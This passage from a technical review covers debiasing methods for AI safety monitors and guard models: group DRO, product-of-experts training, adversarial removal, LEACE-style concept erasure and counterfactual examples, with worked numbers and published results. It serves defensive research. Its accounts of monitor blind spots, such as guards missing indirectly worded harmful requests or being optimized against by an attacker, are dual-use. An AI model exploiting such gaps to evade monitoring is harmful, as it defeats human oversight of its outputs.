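Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced sampling provides most of the benefit and the worst-group objective adds little. Even the benefit of balancing is uncertain, because the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 17 to 20 points at the 99.5% share. That share left about 20 prompts in the other dialects, or two per group. With twice as many, ordinary training was nearly perfect, so adding about 20 prompts helped more than any change of method. The task was also unusually easy, since the harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts. A monitor for less obvious harm might need far more examples.

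Group DRO and balancing can't help when a group has no examples. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found an empty group in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models. All 10,651 refusals among its replies to harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", so a guard trained on it gets no examples of replies that open with an apology and then give the harmful information anyway. In a second dataset, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". To balance the two groups, each harmful refusal would have to count 172 times as much as a harmless one, which makes the guard more likely to memorize the harmful ones.

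Developers can fill such gaps with new examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with generated harmless ones that keep the alarming words where possible. But added examples can also introduce new shortcuts. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a text-based guard model, on 450 harmful requests and a set of ordinary harmless prompts. The guard then flagged 13.7% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 0.4%, because alarming words appeared only in the harmful training examples.

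Karne tried to correct this by adding 1,350 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from OR-Bench. The false alarm rate on XSTest fell to 9.6%, but the guard's detection rate on indirectly worded harmful requests that the monitored model would answer fell from 42% to under 4%. OR-Bench's prompts tend to be indirect as well as alarming, so the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety. Groups defined only by alarming words would not have revealed this new shortcut.

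## Does training alongside a word-only model help?

Training alongside a word-only model has made text classifiers less dependent on known shortcuts, though it often slightly reduces ordinary accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from language inference with BERT. Apart from work on toxicity detection, no published study appears to have tested the method on a safety monitor. The method is appealing because developers don't have to sort prompts into groups; the word-only model estimates how strongly each prompt's words predict a label.

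### How product of experts works

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe the basic method, called product of experts. The developer trains the word-only model, holds it fixed, and then trains the main model, which will become the monitor. If p_b is the word-only model's probability for each label and p_m is the main model's, training uses the combined prediction

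p̂ = softmax(log p_b + log p_m)

This multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to 1. Training adjusts only the main model to reduce the loss of p̂. Afterwards the developer discards the word-only model and uses p_m alone. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed a similar method at about the same time. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trained the two models together instead of one after the other.

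Suppose the word-only model gives every prompt with an alarming word a 0.9 probability of harm, and the main model, which has learned nothing yet, gives 0.5. The combined probability, p̂, is 0.9. Each example pushes the main model's log-odds by an amount that depends on the error, p̂ − y, where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The table applies this to the 500 prompts containing the word from the earlier 1,000-prompt example.

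| Prompts with the word | Number | Error, ordinary training | Error, product of experts | Total push, ordinary training | Total push, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 225 toward harm | 45 toward harm |
| Harmless | 50 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 25 toward safety | 45 toward safety |

Each harmless exception now counts nine times as much as a typical harmful prompt. The totals cancel, so the word's weight in the main model stays at zero. If the input also contains the intent signal, which is right for 85% of prompts, the main model gives intent its full weight of 1.73. Balancing the groups would produce the same monitor.

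### When a word is more reliable in some prompts than in others

The method assumes that the words and the rest of the prompt are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues show that the probability of a label is then proportional to p(label | rest of prompt) × p(label | words) / p(label). They left out the division by p(label), mostly because their classes were balanced or because they wanted to remove any preference for common answers. If harmful prompts are rare in a monitor's training data, leaving it out makes the main model score prompts as though half of them were harmful, and the developer has to adjust the threshold.

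The independence assumption fails if the main model can tell where the word is reliable. In the earlier two-environment example, 96% of the chat prompts containing the word were harmful, compared with 84% of the forum prompts. A word-only model trained on both predicts a 90% chance of harm for any prompt containing the word. The main model can improve the combined prediction by adding 0.98 to the word-only model's log-odds for chat prompts with the word and subtracting 0.54 for forum prompts with it. These adjustments remain after the developer discards the word-only model, so the monitor still reacts to the word and, on the forum, treats it as a sign of safety.

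Clark and colleagues produced this failure deliberately. They added a token to MultiNLI hypotheses that usually indicated the correct label, and a second token that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that token indicated, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33%.

Their remedy, learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much to use its partner on each example:

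p̂ = softmax(log p_m + g(x) · log p_b)

Here g(x) is a learned non-negative number. In the same experiment, it was close to 0 when the token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. Accuracy on test data with random tokens was 63.2% with ordinary training, 71.9% with product of experts and 75.8% with learned-mixin. A model trained without the shortcut reached 78.9%.

However, g(x) can also fall to nearly zero on every example, which makes the method almost the same as ordinary training. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test whose passages contain misleading sentences that share many words with the question. Learned-mixin scored 42.3 there, about the same as ordinary training's 42.5. Clark and colleagues then added a penalty on the entropy of the partner's contribution to help keep g(x) above zero. This raised the score to 51.8 but lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD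 questions from 80.6 to 75.9. They chose the penalty's strength using the test set, so the gain is probably overstated.

### Reweighting and softer labels

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also proposed debiased focal loss, which weights each example directly instead of combining predictions:

loss = −(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m

Both probabilities are for the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 1, each harmful prompt in the table gets a weight of 0.1 and each harmless one 0.9, so the two groups have equal total weight. With γ = 2, the default, the weights are 0.01 and 0.81, and the 50 harmless prompts outweigh the 450 harmful ones nine to one. A classifier whose only input is the word would then give prompts containing it a 10% probability of being harmful, which reverses the shortcut instead of removing it.

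*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) introduces confidence regularization, which keeps every training example but changes the target. The developer trains a "teacher" model the ordinary way, then softens its predictions on examples that the biased partner gets right. If the teacher is 99% confident in the correct label, the main model's target for that label is 61% when the partner gives it a 90% probability, and 98% when the partner gives it 10%. The main model still learns from the examples the partner gets right, but is trained to be less confident about them.

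These methods require the developer to know the shortcut. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-built partner with a very small language model, TinyBERT, trained on the same data. They expected a model with so little capacity to learn mostly shortcuts. TinyBERT learned both known shortcuts without a word list. In 43% of its 1,000 most confident errors on MultiNLI, it wrongly answered "contradiction" when the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43% it wrongly answered "entailment" when the sentences shared many words.

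### Results from 2019 and 2020

All these teams trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, where two sentences can share words without one entailing the other. The table compares each method with the same team's ordinary training. The weak-learner version is from Sanh and colleagues, and the other product-of-experts and learned-mixin results are from Clark and colleagues.

| Method | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, debiased | HANS, ordinary | HANS, debiased |
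|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 84.2% | 83.0% | 62.4% | 67.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.2% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.2% | 84.0% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.5% | 84.0% | 61.9% | 69.3% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3% | 84.3% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Product of experts, weak learner | 84.5% | 81.4% | 62.4% | 68.8% |

Every method helped, but all remained far from solving HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The more elaborate methods were not clearly better than the simple ones. In Clark and colleagues' test, simple reweighting with γ = 1 reached 69.2%, ahead of product of experts and learned-mixin.

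There is also a trade-off that the averages don't show. With Sanh and colleagues' weak learner, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on pairs where word overlap is misleading, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on pairs where it points to the right answer. A monitor with the same pattern would wrongly flag fewer harmless prompts that contain alarming words, but miss more harmful prompts that contain them.

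Word overlap is also an imperfect stand-in for an alarming word. The vocabulary of the hypothesis is a closer one, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues targeted it with a partner model that saw only the hypothesis. On SNLI examples that such a model gets wrong, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.2% with product of experts and to 83.0% with debiased focal loss. The same approach on MultiNLI did not improve accuracy on HANS, so the correction covered only the shortcut that the partner had learned. Using one partner for each shortcut improved accuracy on both tests.

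### Legitimate evidence, calibration and the partner's strength

A word-only model learns real evidence along with shortcuts. If the name of a toxin is the main sign that a protein-design request is dangerous, the word-only model will use it and the monitor may never learn to use it. Utama and colleagues found that most of the accuracy that product of experts lost on MultiNLI came from examples the biased model already got right. Adding the biased model back after training restored that accuracy but also undid the improvement on HANS.

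Mixing in some of the ordinary training loss is a better compromise. When Sanh and colleagues did this, MultiNLI accuracy recovered from 81.4% to 83.3%, while average accuracy on HANS fell by less than a point. Confidence regularization avoided the drop in accuracy on MultiNLI, but not on a dataset of paired questions where word overlap alone could solve almost 80% of the training examples. The word-only model solved so many of these that too few were left with a useful target.

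The word-only model's confidence matters as much as its accuracy. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved that inaccurate probabilities from the biased model can damage debiasing, and found that correcting them first consistently improved accuracy on challenge sets. Naive Bayes is especially prone to this because it treats every word as independent evidence. Suppose two alarming words always occur together, and 90% of the prompts that contain them are harmful. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice and estimates a 98.8% chance of harm. The harmless exceptions then outweigh the harmful prompts nine to one, and the main model learns that the words are a sign of safety. Halving the log-odds would fix this example.

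Training alongside a word-only model can also make the main model's probabilities less accurate. In the 1,000-prompt example, a prompt with both the word and a signal of harmful intent has a 98% chance of being harmful, but the main model gives it 85% because it ignores the word. Measured effects on MultiNLI are mixed. Utama and colleagues report an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 9.0 points for ordinary training, compared with 7.7 for product of experts, 9.9 for learned-mixin and 5.4 for confidence regularization.

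A partner model that is too strong can make the monitor learn the shortcut in reverse. When Sanh and colleagues used a partner with 41 million parameters instead of 4 million, the main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, but 3% on the other HANS pairs and 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. A monitor with this fault would look excellent if it were tested only on harmless prompts with alarming words.

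### Newer tests

The most relevant recent tests involve reward models, which score a language model's replies so that further training can favor the better ones. Reward models tend to prefer long replies. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model alongside a smaller model, which they later discarded. They added random noise to the smaller model's input so that it would learn length rather than meaning. Across three base models, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. Some correlation may be legitimate, since a longer reply can be more helpful, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not eliminate the bias.

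*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) retested the approach and found little benefit. The paper used several reward models to train two language models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. Replacing an ordinary reward model with the product-of-experts version lowered one language model's average from 63.3 to 63.1 and raised the other's from 56.9 to 57.9. The paper's own method, which penalizes information about length in the reward model's internal features, reached 66.2 and 59.3.

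Correcting for length can also go too far or create a new problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that length corrections can make reward models prefer short wrong answers to correct ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The language model's replies became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. This experiment did not use product of experts, and a monitor would face the same pressure only if someone optimized text against its scores, as an attacker might.

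*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a recent experiment, provides little evidence about the method despite its title. It gives each example less weight the more confident the hypothesis-only model is, even when that model is wrong. With this weighting, harmful and harmless prompts containing the same alarming word would get equal weight, so exceptions to the word's usual label would count no more than before.

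### Setting it up for a monitor

For an activation probe, the natural partner is a naive Bayes classifier on words and short word sequences. The developer would train it on one part of the data and compute its log-odds of harm, ℓ(x), on another, because a model's confidence on its own training prompts is usually too high. After calibrating ℓ(x), the developer would fit the probe with

p̂ = σ(w·x + b + ℓ(x))

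where σ converts log-odds into a probability, and then drop ℓ(x) when using the probe. This is logistic regression with a fixed offset for each prompt, so it needs almost no extra computation. For a guard model, the developer would add the partner's log-probabilities to those of the "safe" and "unsafe" answers during training.

This setup would not work for a probe that can fit its training data perfectly. As the probe's weights grow, the fixed offset from the word-only model matters less, and the probe approaches the same max-margin solution as under ordinary training. The developer would need to stop early or penalize large weights, as with group DRO. If the developer trains the monitor's whole network, the word may remain easy to find in that network even when the probe ignores it, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) warns.

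The word-only partner also has to capture the shortcut that the probe uses. Unlike naive Bayes, a probe can respond to violent vocabulary missing from the training data. A partner that uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for related words) would cover more of that vocabulary, but it might also absorb more of the legitimate evidence.

Finally, the data must contain enough examples that the word-only model gets wrong. The naive Bayes classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained were more than 95% accurate on most pairs of datasets, which leaves fewer than 50 such examples in 1,000 prompts, and some of those may be labeling errors. In WildGuardMix, Feng and colleagues found no harmful refusals, so a word-only model that recognizes refusals would classify all of them correctly, and the main model would learn almost nothing from them.

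## Can word information be erased from a monitor's features?

A developer can erase information about a listed word from the features a probe reads, so that no linear classifier trained to detect the word does better than a constant guess. But an eraser fitted to ordinary training data also removes evidence of harm, and nonlinear classifiers can often still detect the word. Erasure changes the features themselves, whereas group DRO and product of experts leave the word in the features and train the monitor to give it less weight.

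### Training an encoder against an adversary

Adversarial removal trains three networks together. An encoder h turns a text x into features, a classifier c predicts the label y from those features, and an adversary a tries to predict the shortcut z, such as whether the text contains an alarming word. The objective is

min over h and c, max over a, of Σ [ L(c(h(x)), y) − λ·L(a(h(x)), z) ]

where L is the loss and λ sets the strength of the removal. The adversary maximizes the expression by reducing its own loss. The encoder minimizes it by helping the classifier and hindering the adversary. In practice, developers insert a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes features forward unchanged, but during training it multiplies the gradient going back to the encoder by −λ. Each change that would have helped the adversary therefore becomes a change that hurts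 it.

When the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, the shortcut appears to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg checked whether it was by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier on its features (*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, 2018). Their encoders predicted a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while adversaries tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. The race labels came from an automatic estimate based partly on the words in the tweets, so they approximate a lexical shortcut fairly closely.

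In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture reached 56.0% when trained and tested on the same tweets, and 59.7% on tweets outside the adversarial training. Without an adversary, accuracy was 64.5%. The method had therefore removed some of the information about race, but some remained that the adversary did not detect. Larger adversaries did not help in this task. Using five adversaries reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the main task.

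Those data were balanced, with race unrelated to sentiment. When Elazar and Goldberg made the two correlated, as a shortcut and a label would be, the new classifier recovered race 73.5% of the time without an adversary and 60.6% with one. With larger adversaries, it recovered race more often, 64% to 69% of the time. Five adversaries reduced the rate to 58.6%, but accuracy on sentiment fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. Some of that drop is expected, because race helped predict sentiment in these data.

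Rare words may explain part of the leak. Elazar and Goldberg found that tweets from which the new classifiers consistently identified the writer's race contained rarer words than tweets the classifiers labeled at random. They suspect that these words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide them. Any single alarming word is also rare in a monitor's data.

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) found a similar result on SNLI in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*. They trained an adversary to predict the label from the features of the hypothesis alone. Test accuracy barely changed, from 84.2% to 83.6%, but a new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis features came close to the roughly 69% accuracy of a model trained only on hypotheses. Even features from an encoder with random weights gave 63.3%, compared with 34.3% for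 always choosing the most common label. They suggest that the information came from the encoder's input, pretrained word vectors that stayed fixed during training.

The second method paired some hypotheses with random premises and reversed the gradient for those pairs. Even with the settings that did best on validation data, test accuracy fell to 78.3%, and accuracy on the SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong fell from 68.0% to 55.6%. Accuracy on those examples should rise when a model stops relying on the hypothesis alone, so the method probably destroyed useful information as well. Stronger settings left less information than the random encoder, but accuracy fell further.

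### More adversaries and smaller features

In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) varied the number of adversaries and the number of features. After training on SNLI, they froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis features and recorded the highest accuracy. For comparison, always guessing the most common of the three labels gives about 34%.

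| Features | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 10 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65% | 44% | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| 512 | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| 1,024 | 66% | 58% | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| 2,048 | 66% | 62% | 58% | 57% | 53% |

One adversary removes most of the recoverable bias from 256 features but little of it from 2,048. Twenty adversaries remove more from the 2,048 features, but still a smaller share than one removes from 256. Current language models have several thousand activations per layer, so bias would probably be difficult to remove from a monitor built on one.

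The table also makes the method look better than it is, because both the adversaries and the new classifiers were linear. With 512 features and five linear adversaries, a new linear classifier reached 44%, but a new nonlinear one reached 66%, about the same as a linear classifier without an adversary. With nonlinear adversaries, the nonlinear classifier still reached 60%.

Cleaner features did help the models on other data. Over 13 test sets, models trained with 20 adversaries gained 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.6 for one adversary and 1.2 for product of experts. Most of the gain came from two datasets on which the ordinary model scored only 38% and 30%. On the hard SNLI examples, which test for this shortcut, product of experts gained 4.2 points, compared with 1.7 for 20 adversaries.

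### Projection, the counterpart for probes

An activation probe has no encoder to train, since the monitored model's weights stay fixed. The developer can instead multiply the activations by a fixed projection matrix, which removes certain directions, before passing them to the probe. There are several ways to choose these directions.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to detect the word, removes the direction of the classifier's weight vector from the activations, and repeats. One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each contain part of the information. The classifier may also use evidence of harm that accompanies the word, in which case INLP removes that evidence too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma have analyzed this weakness.

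R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), treats the search as a game, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as being between a linear predictor optimized to recover the concept and a limited-rank transformation optimized to prevent recovery. For attributes of face photographs such as "glasses" and "smile", removing a single direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to within one point of what it would get by always choosing the more common answer. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* also reports that fine-tuning BERT models against an adversary, the method used in the earlier experiments, did not make gender any harder to predict.

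*LEACE* (2023) replaces the search with a formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Here E[x] is the average activation vector. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the direction that covaries with the word in the whitened activations. LEACE centers and whitens x, finds the part correlated with the word, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original x. For a yes-or-no property, it removes at most one direction.

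LEACE provably prevents any linear classifier from predicting the word with a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the usual training losses. This holds if and only if the average activation vector is the same for texts with and without the word. Among all linear erasers with this property, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. The proof applies to the data used to fit the eraser, so the two averages may differ slightly on new prompts.

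INLP does much more damage than LEACE. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical information from BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. INLP used 779 projections to remove 41 types of grammatical relation, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.7%, so most of INLP's effect may have had nothing to do with grammar. LEACE needed 41 directions and left accuracy at 86.8%. Mean projection, a simpler method that removes the directions between class averages, left it at 79.5%. Erasing one word takes far fewer directions than erasing 41 classes, but INLP's tendency to remove too much would still be a reason to prefer LEACE.

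When Fomin deleted individual shortcut features, their information survived in other features. LEACE also avoids this problem, because it acts on all the activations together, so no linear combination of them can restore the word. However, the user must specify which word to erase.

### What goes with the word

Suppose each activation vector has two coordinates, x = (y, z). The coordinate y is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and z is 1 if the prompt contains the alarming word and −1 if it doesn't. In the earlier set of 1,000 prompts, y and z agree in 900 cases, so their correlation is 0.8. LEACE subtracts from each coordinate the part that z predicts, which is 0.8z for y and z for z itself, leaving (y − 0.8z, 0).

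| Prompts | Number | Harm coordinate before erasure | After LEACE fitted to these prompts | After LEACE fitted to balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the word | 450 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Harmful, without the word | 50 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Harmless, with the word | 50 | −1 | −1.8 | −1 |
| Harmless, without the word | 450 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |

The harm coordinate keeps only 36% of its variance. Its average is zero for both the 500 prompts with the word and the 500 without it, as the proof requires. Among prompts with the same label, however, the coordinate is now 1.6 lower when the word is present, so a probe trained on this coordinate would treat the word as a sign of safety.

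A threshold of zero still separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, but only because this example has no noise. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the harm coordinate. The same threshold is then 97.7% accurate before erasure and 69.0% after. Almost all the errors fall in the two large groups, where erasure has shrunk the gap between harmful and harmless prompts from 2 to 0.4.

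Other linear erasers have the same problem. *LEACE* proves that a linear map meets the guarantee only if it sends the features' covariances with the word, here (0.8, 1), to zero. In two dimensions, every such map leaves only multiples of y − 0.8z. SPLINCE, a variant designed to preserve the features' covariance with the label, would divide y − 0.8z by 0.36. This would restore its covariance with harm but magnify the noise and the word's reversed effect by the same factor.

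He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the conflict is general. Suppose 90% of prompts with the word are harmful, as are 10% of prompts without it. If a linear score ignores the word within each label and averages M for harmful prompts and m for harmless ones, prompts with the word average 0.9M + 0.1m and prompts without it average 0.1M + 0.9m. The difference is 0.8(M − m), which is zero only if the score does not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the word and the label are correlated, an eraser that makes the averages with and without the word equal therefore either removes the linear signal of harm or leaves the word detectable within a label. LEACE imposes a weak form of marginal independence, but conditional independence is usually better for a monitor.

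He and colleagues add that a score can still help rank prompts by whether they contain the word, even when its average is the same with and without the word. In the two-dimensional example, ranking prompts by the erased coordinate identifies those with the word at an AUROC of 0.81, even though no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess.

### Fitting the eraser on balanced data

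The developer can fix this by fitting LEACE on equal numbers of prompts from the four groups. The harm coordinate is then uncorrelated with the word, so LEACE removes only the second coordinate and leaves (y, 0). The developer can then apply this eraser, without refitting it, to all 1,000 prompts and train the probe on the result. One can still guess from the probe's score whether a prompt contains the word and be right 90% of the time, but only because harmful prompts usually contain it.

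Balancing the groups by subsampling leaves 50 prompts per group, or 200 in all. If only the eraser is fitted on this sample, the probe can still learn from the full 1,000 prompts, which it couldn't do if it were trained on the balanced groups itself. But 200 prompts are few for estimating how thousands of activations vary together, so the eraser could miss part of the word's effect or remove a direction that correlates with the word only by chance.

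He and colleagues offer an alternative that uses the unbalanced data directly. Their task-conditional LEACE treats each label separately, removing the differences between examples with and without the property. They tested it on images. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with that diagnosis. Task-conditional LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost to ordinary LEACE, and it left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as ordinary LEACE did. Like balancing, the method requires examples in all four groups.

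Neither remedy makes it safe to erase a word that the monitor needs, such as the name of a toxin in a protein-design request.

### Erasure and transfer between domains

Erasure can also change how a probe performs on data unlike its training set. The best evidence comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, in which Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) erased truthfulness itself rather than a shortcut. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others but mostly failed on two further tests, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One test used sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match the user's. In the other, the prompt asks for dishonesty, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on all these domains together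 did well on each of them.

Ying and colleagues then used LEACE to erase the directions that predict truth for one type and trained new probes on what remained. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, while probes trained on the other types still worked perfectly on their own type. Depending on which type had been erased, some pairs of the other types still shared a direction that let probes transfer between them, and others no longer did.

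A second experiment used a two-stage version of INLP, called stratified INLP, to separate directions that work across domains from those specific to one domain. The first stage trains a probe on all domains, removes its direction and repeats. The first direction it found was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. Once these shared directions are removed, the second stage applies INLP to each domain separately. The directions found in this stage were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in most others.

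A probe trained on a single domain can use both directions that work across domains and directions that work only in that one, and its accuracy there doesn't show how much it relies on each. If a developer fits a word eraser on one dataset, the eraser might remove a direction that matters for accuracy on other domains without changing accuracy on the familiar data. The developer would have to test the erased probe on other domains to find out. Ying and colleagues found that transfer between domains could be predicted almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes' weight vectors that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. Computing this measure requires a probe already trained on the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

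For lie detection, they advise training on data as diverse as possible, without assuming that the data cover every kind of deception. Erasing a direction cannot replace diverse data, because if the training data contain no sycophantic lies, nothing in training pushes the probe to learn the direction that marks them.

### What nonlinear classifiers still detect

*What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) observes that linear projections seem to work well in practice even when the classifier that follows is nonlinear. In a more recent test, however, a nonlinear classifier could still recover erased information. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (*MANCE*, 2026) erased sycophancy, gender or safety from the middle layer of 13 language models and trained a small neural network to recover the erased concept. After erasure with LEACE, a linear method, the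 network was still about 18 points more accurate on average than always choosing the most common answer. Results varied widely by concept. Linear erasers were enough for sycophancy, but not for gender, which was correlated with the profession that the erasure was supposed to preserve.

MANCE removes nonlinear information in small steps. It trains a neural network to detect the concept, then moves each activation vector slightly to make the concept harder for that network to detect. It moves vectors only in directions along which similar, unedited activations vary, because other movements are more likely to damage unrelated information. Every eight rounds it trains a new network, since removing one signal can expose another. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and a second correction for differences in how the activations vary within each class.

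When Avitan and colleagues allowed accuracy on a second, preserved property to fall by at most one point, MANCE++ reduced the average leak to 1.6 points across the 33 of 39 combinations of model and concept in which it stayed within that limit. With a three-point limit, which it met in 37 combinations, the average leak was zero. A version without the restriction on movement left a leak of 6 to 10 points. Avitan and colleagues caution that they tested recovery with only one neural network design, so another might recover more, and that they checked for damage only to the properties they had labeled.

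Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder. An encoder e compresses the activation vector x, and a decoder d reconstructs x from the compressed version and the value c of the concept. Training minimizes

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ·HSIC(e(x), c)

HSIC measures statistical dependence and is zero only when its two inputs are independent. The decoder receives the concept separately, so it can still produce a good reconstruction when the encoder leaves the concept out.

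The test was to erase gender from BERT's features of short biographies while keeping the person's profession, one of 28. When the new method had erased enough that a new classifier could identify gender only about 56% of the time, which is roughly chance, profession could still be identified with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear eraser, kept 56% accuracy on profession, or 61% when it used profession labels. On Llama 3.2 1B, the new method kept about 81% accuracy on profession, against 66% to 74% for Obliviator, but gender was still identifiable about 63% of the time, more than on BERT.

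Because a linear probe can't combine activations nonlinearly, it needs these methods less than a neural-network probe does. A probe that takes the maximum score over all tokens is an exception, since LEACE equalizes average scores, not maximums. A monitor that screens all traffic also needs to be fast. MANCE repeats a search for similar activations and a matrix decomposition for every vector in every round, which would probably cancel much of a probe's speed advantage. The autoencoder needs only one pass through its encoder.

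Complete nonlinear erasure is also riskier than LEACE on unbalanced data. If a monitor's features are fully independent of the word, its decisions are too, and such a monitor can be at most 60% accurate on the 1,000 prompts. Simai and colleagues prove that their method can remove a concept and preserve everything else, but the proof assumes that the concept is independent of the rest. In their simulation, small departures from this assumption did little harm. But a correlation of 0.8 between the word and the label is large, so a developer would need to balance the groups before using a nonlinear eraser too.

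## Do counterfactual training examples work?

Counterfactual training examples can break the link between a word and the label in a monitor's training data, but they may not improve the monitor. In natural language inference, they helped no more than the same amount of ordinary data and sometimes strengthened a shortcut. Some guard models trained on counterfactual examples perform well, but no published study of text monitors appears to have separated the effect of these examples from the effect of adding data.

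Counterfactual augmentation creates new prompts, whereas the other remedies use prompts the developer already has. It can therefore add examples to a group that has few or none.

### Two kinds of pair

A flipped pair keeps most of the vocabulary but changes the intent, as in "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Since "kill" appears under both labels, the monitor has to use something else to tell them apart. A reworded pair keeps the intent but changes the vocabulary, as in "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I end someone's life?" Both texts have the same label, so any difference in their scores is a mistake. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain that edits that preserve the label keep a model from being too sensitive to changes, while edits that flip it keep the model from being too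 insensitive.

Editing harmful prompts to make them harmless mainly reduces false alarms, because it adds harmless examples that contain alarming words. It doesn't add new ways of asking for harm. To catch harmful requests that are worded differently, a developer also needs reworded pairs or paraphrase-consistency training, which penalizes a monitor for scoring two wordings of the same request differently.

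The table shows how flipped pairs affect the 1,000 prompts used earlier. The last column is the correlation between the word and the label.

| Training prompts | Harmful, with the word | Harmful, without | Harmless, with the word | Harmless, without | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 0.80 |
| Plus a harmless twin of each harmful prompt, with the word kept | 450 | 50 | 500 | 500 | 0.39 |
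| Plus a harmless twin of each harmful prompt, with the word deleted | 450 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 0.85 |
| Plus an opposite twin of all 1,000 prompts, with the word kept | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Adding harmless twins only halves the correlation, because half of the harmless prompts still lack the word while nearly all the harmful ones contain it. A prompt with the word is now harmful 47% of the time, compared with 9% for a prompt without it. Eliminating the correlation also requires a harmful twin for every harmless prompt. Rewording all 1,000 prompts to remove the word where it was present and add it where it was absent would give the same final counts.

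The third row shows how a reasonable-looking edit can backfire. Replacing "kill" with "help" is the shortest way to make "How can I kill a person?" harmless, but training on many such edits teaches the monitor to associate "kill" more strongly with harm. The instructions for writing the twins must therefore require keeping the alarming word.

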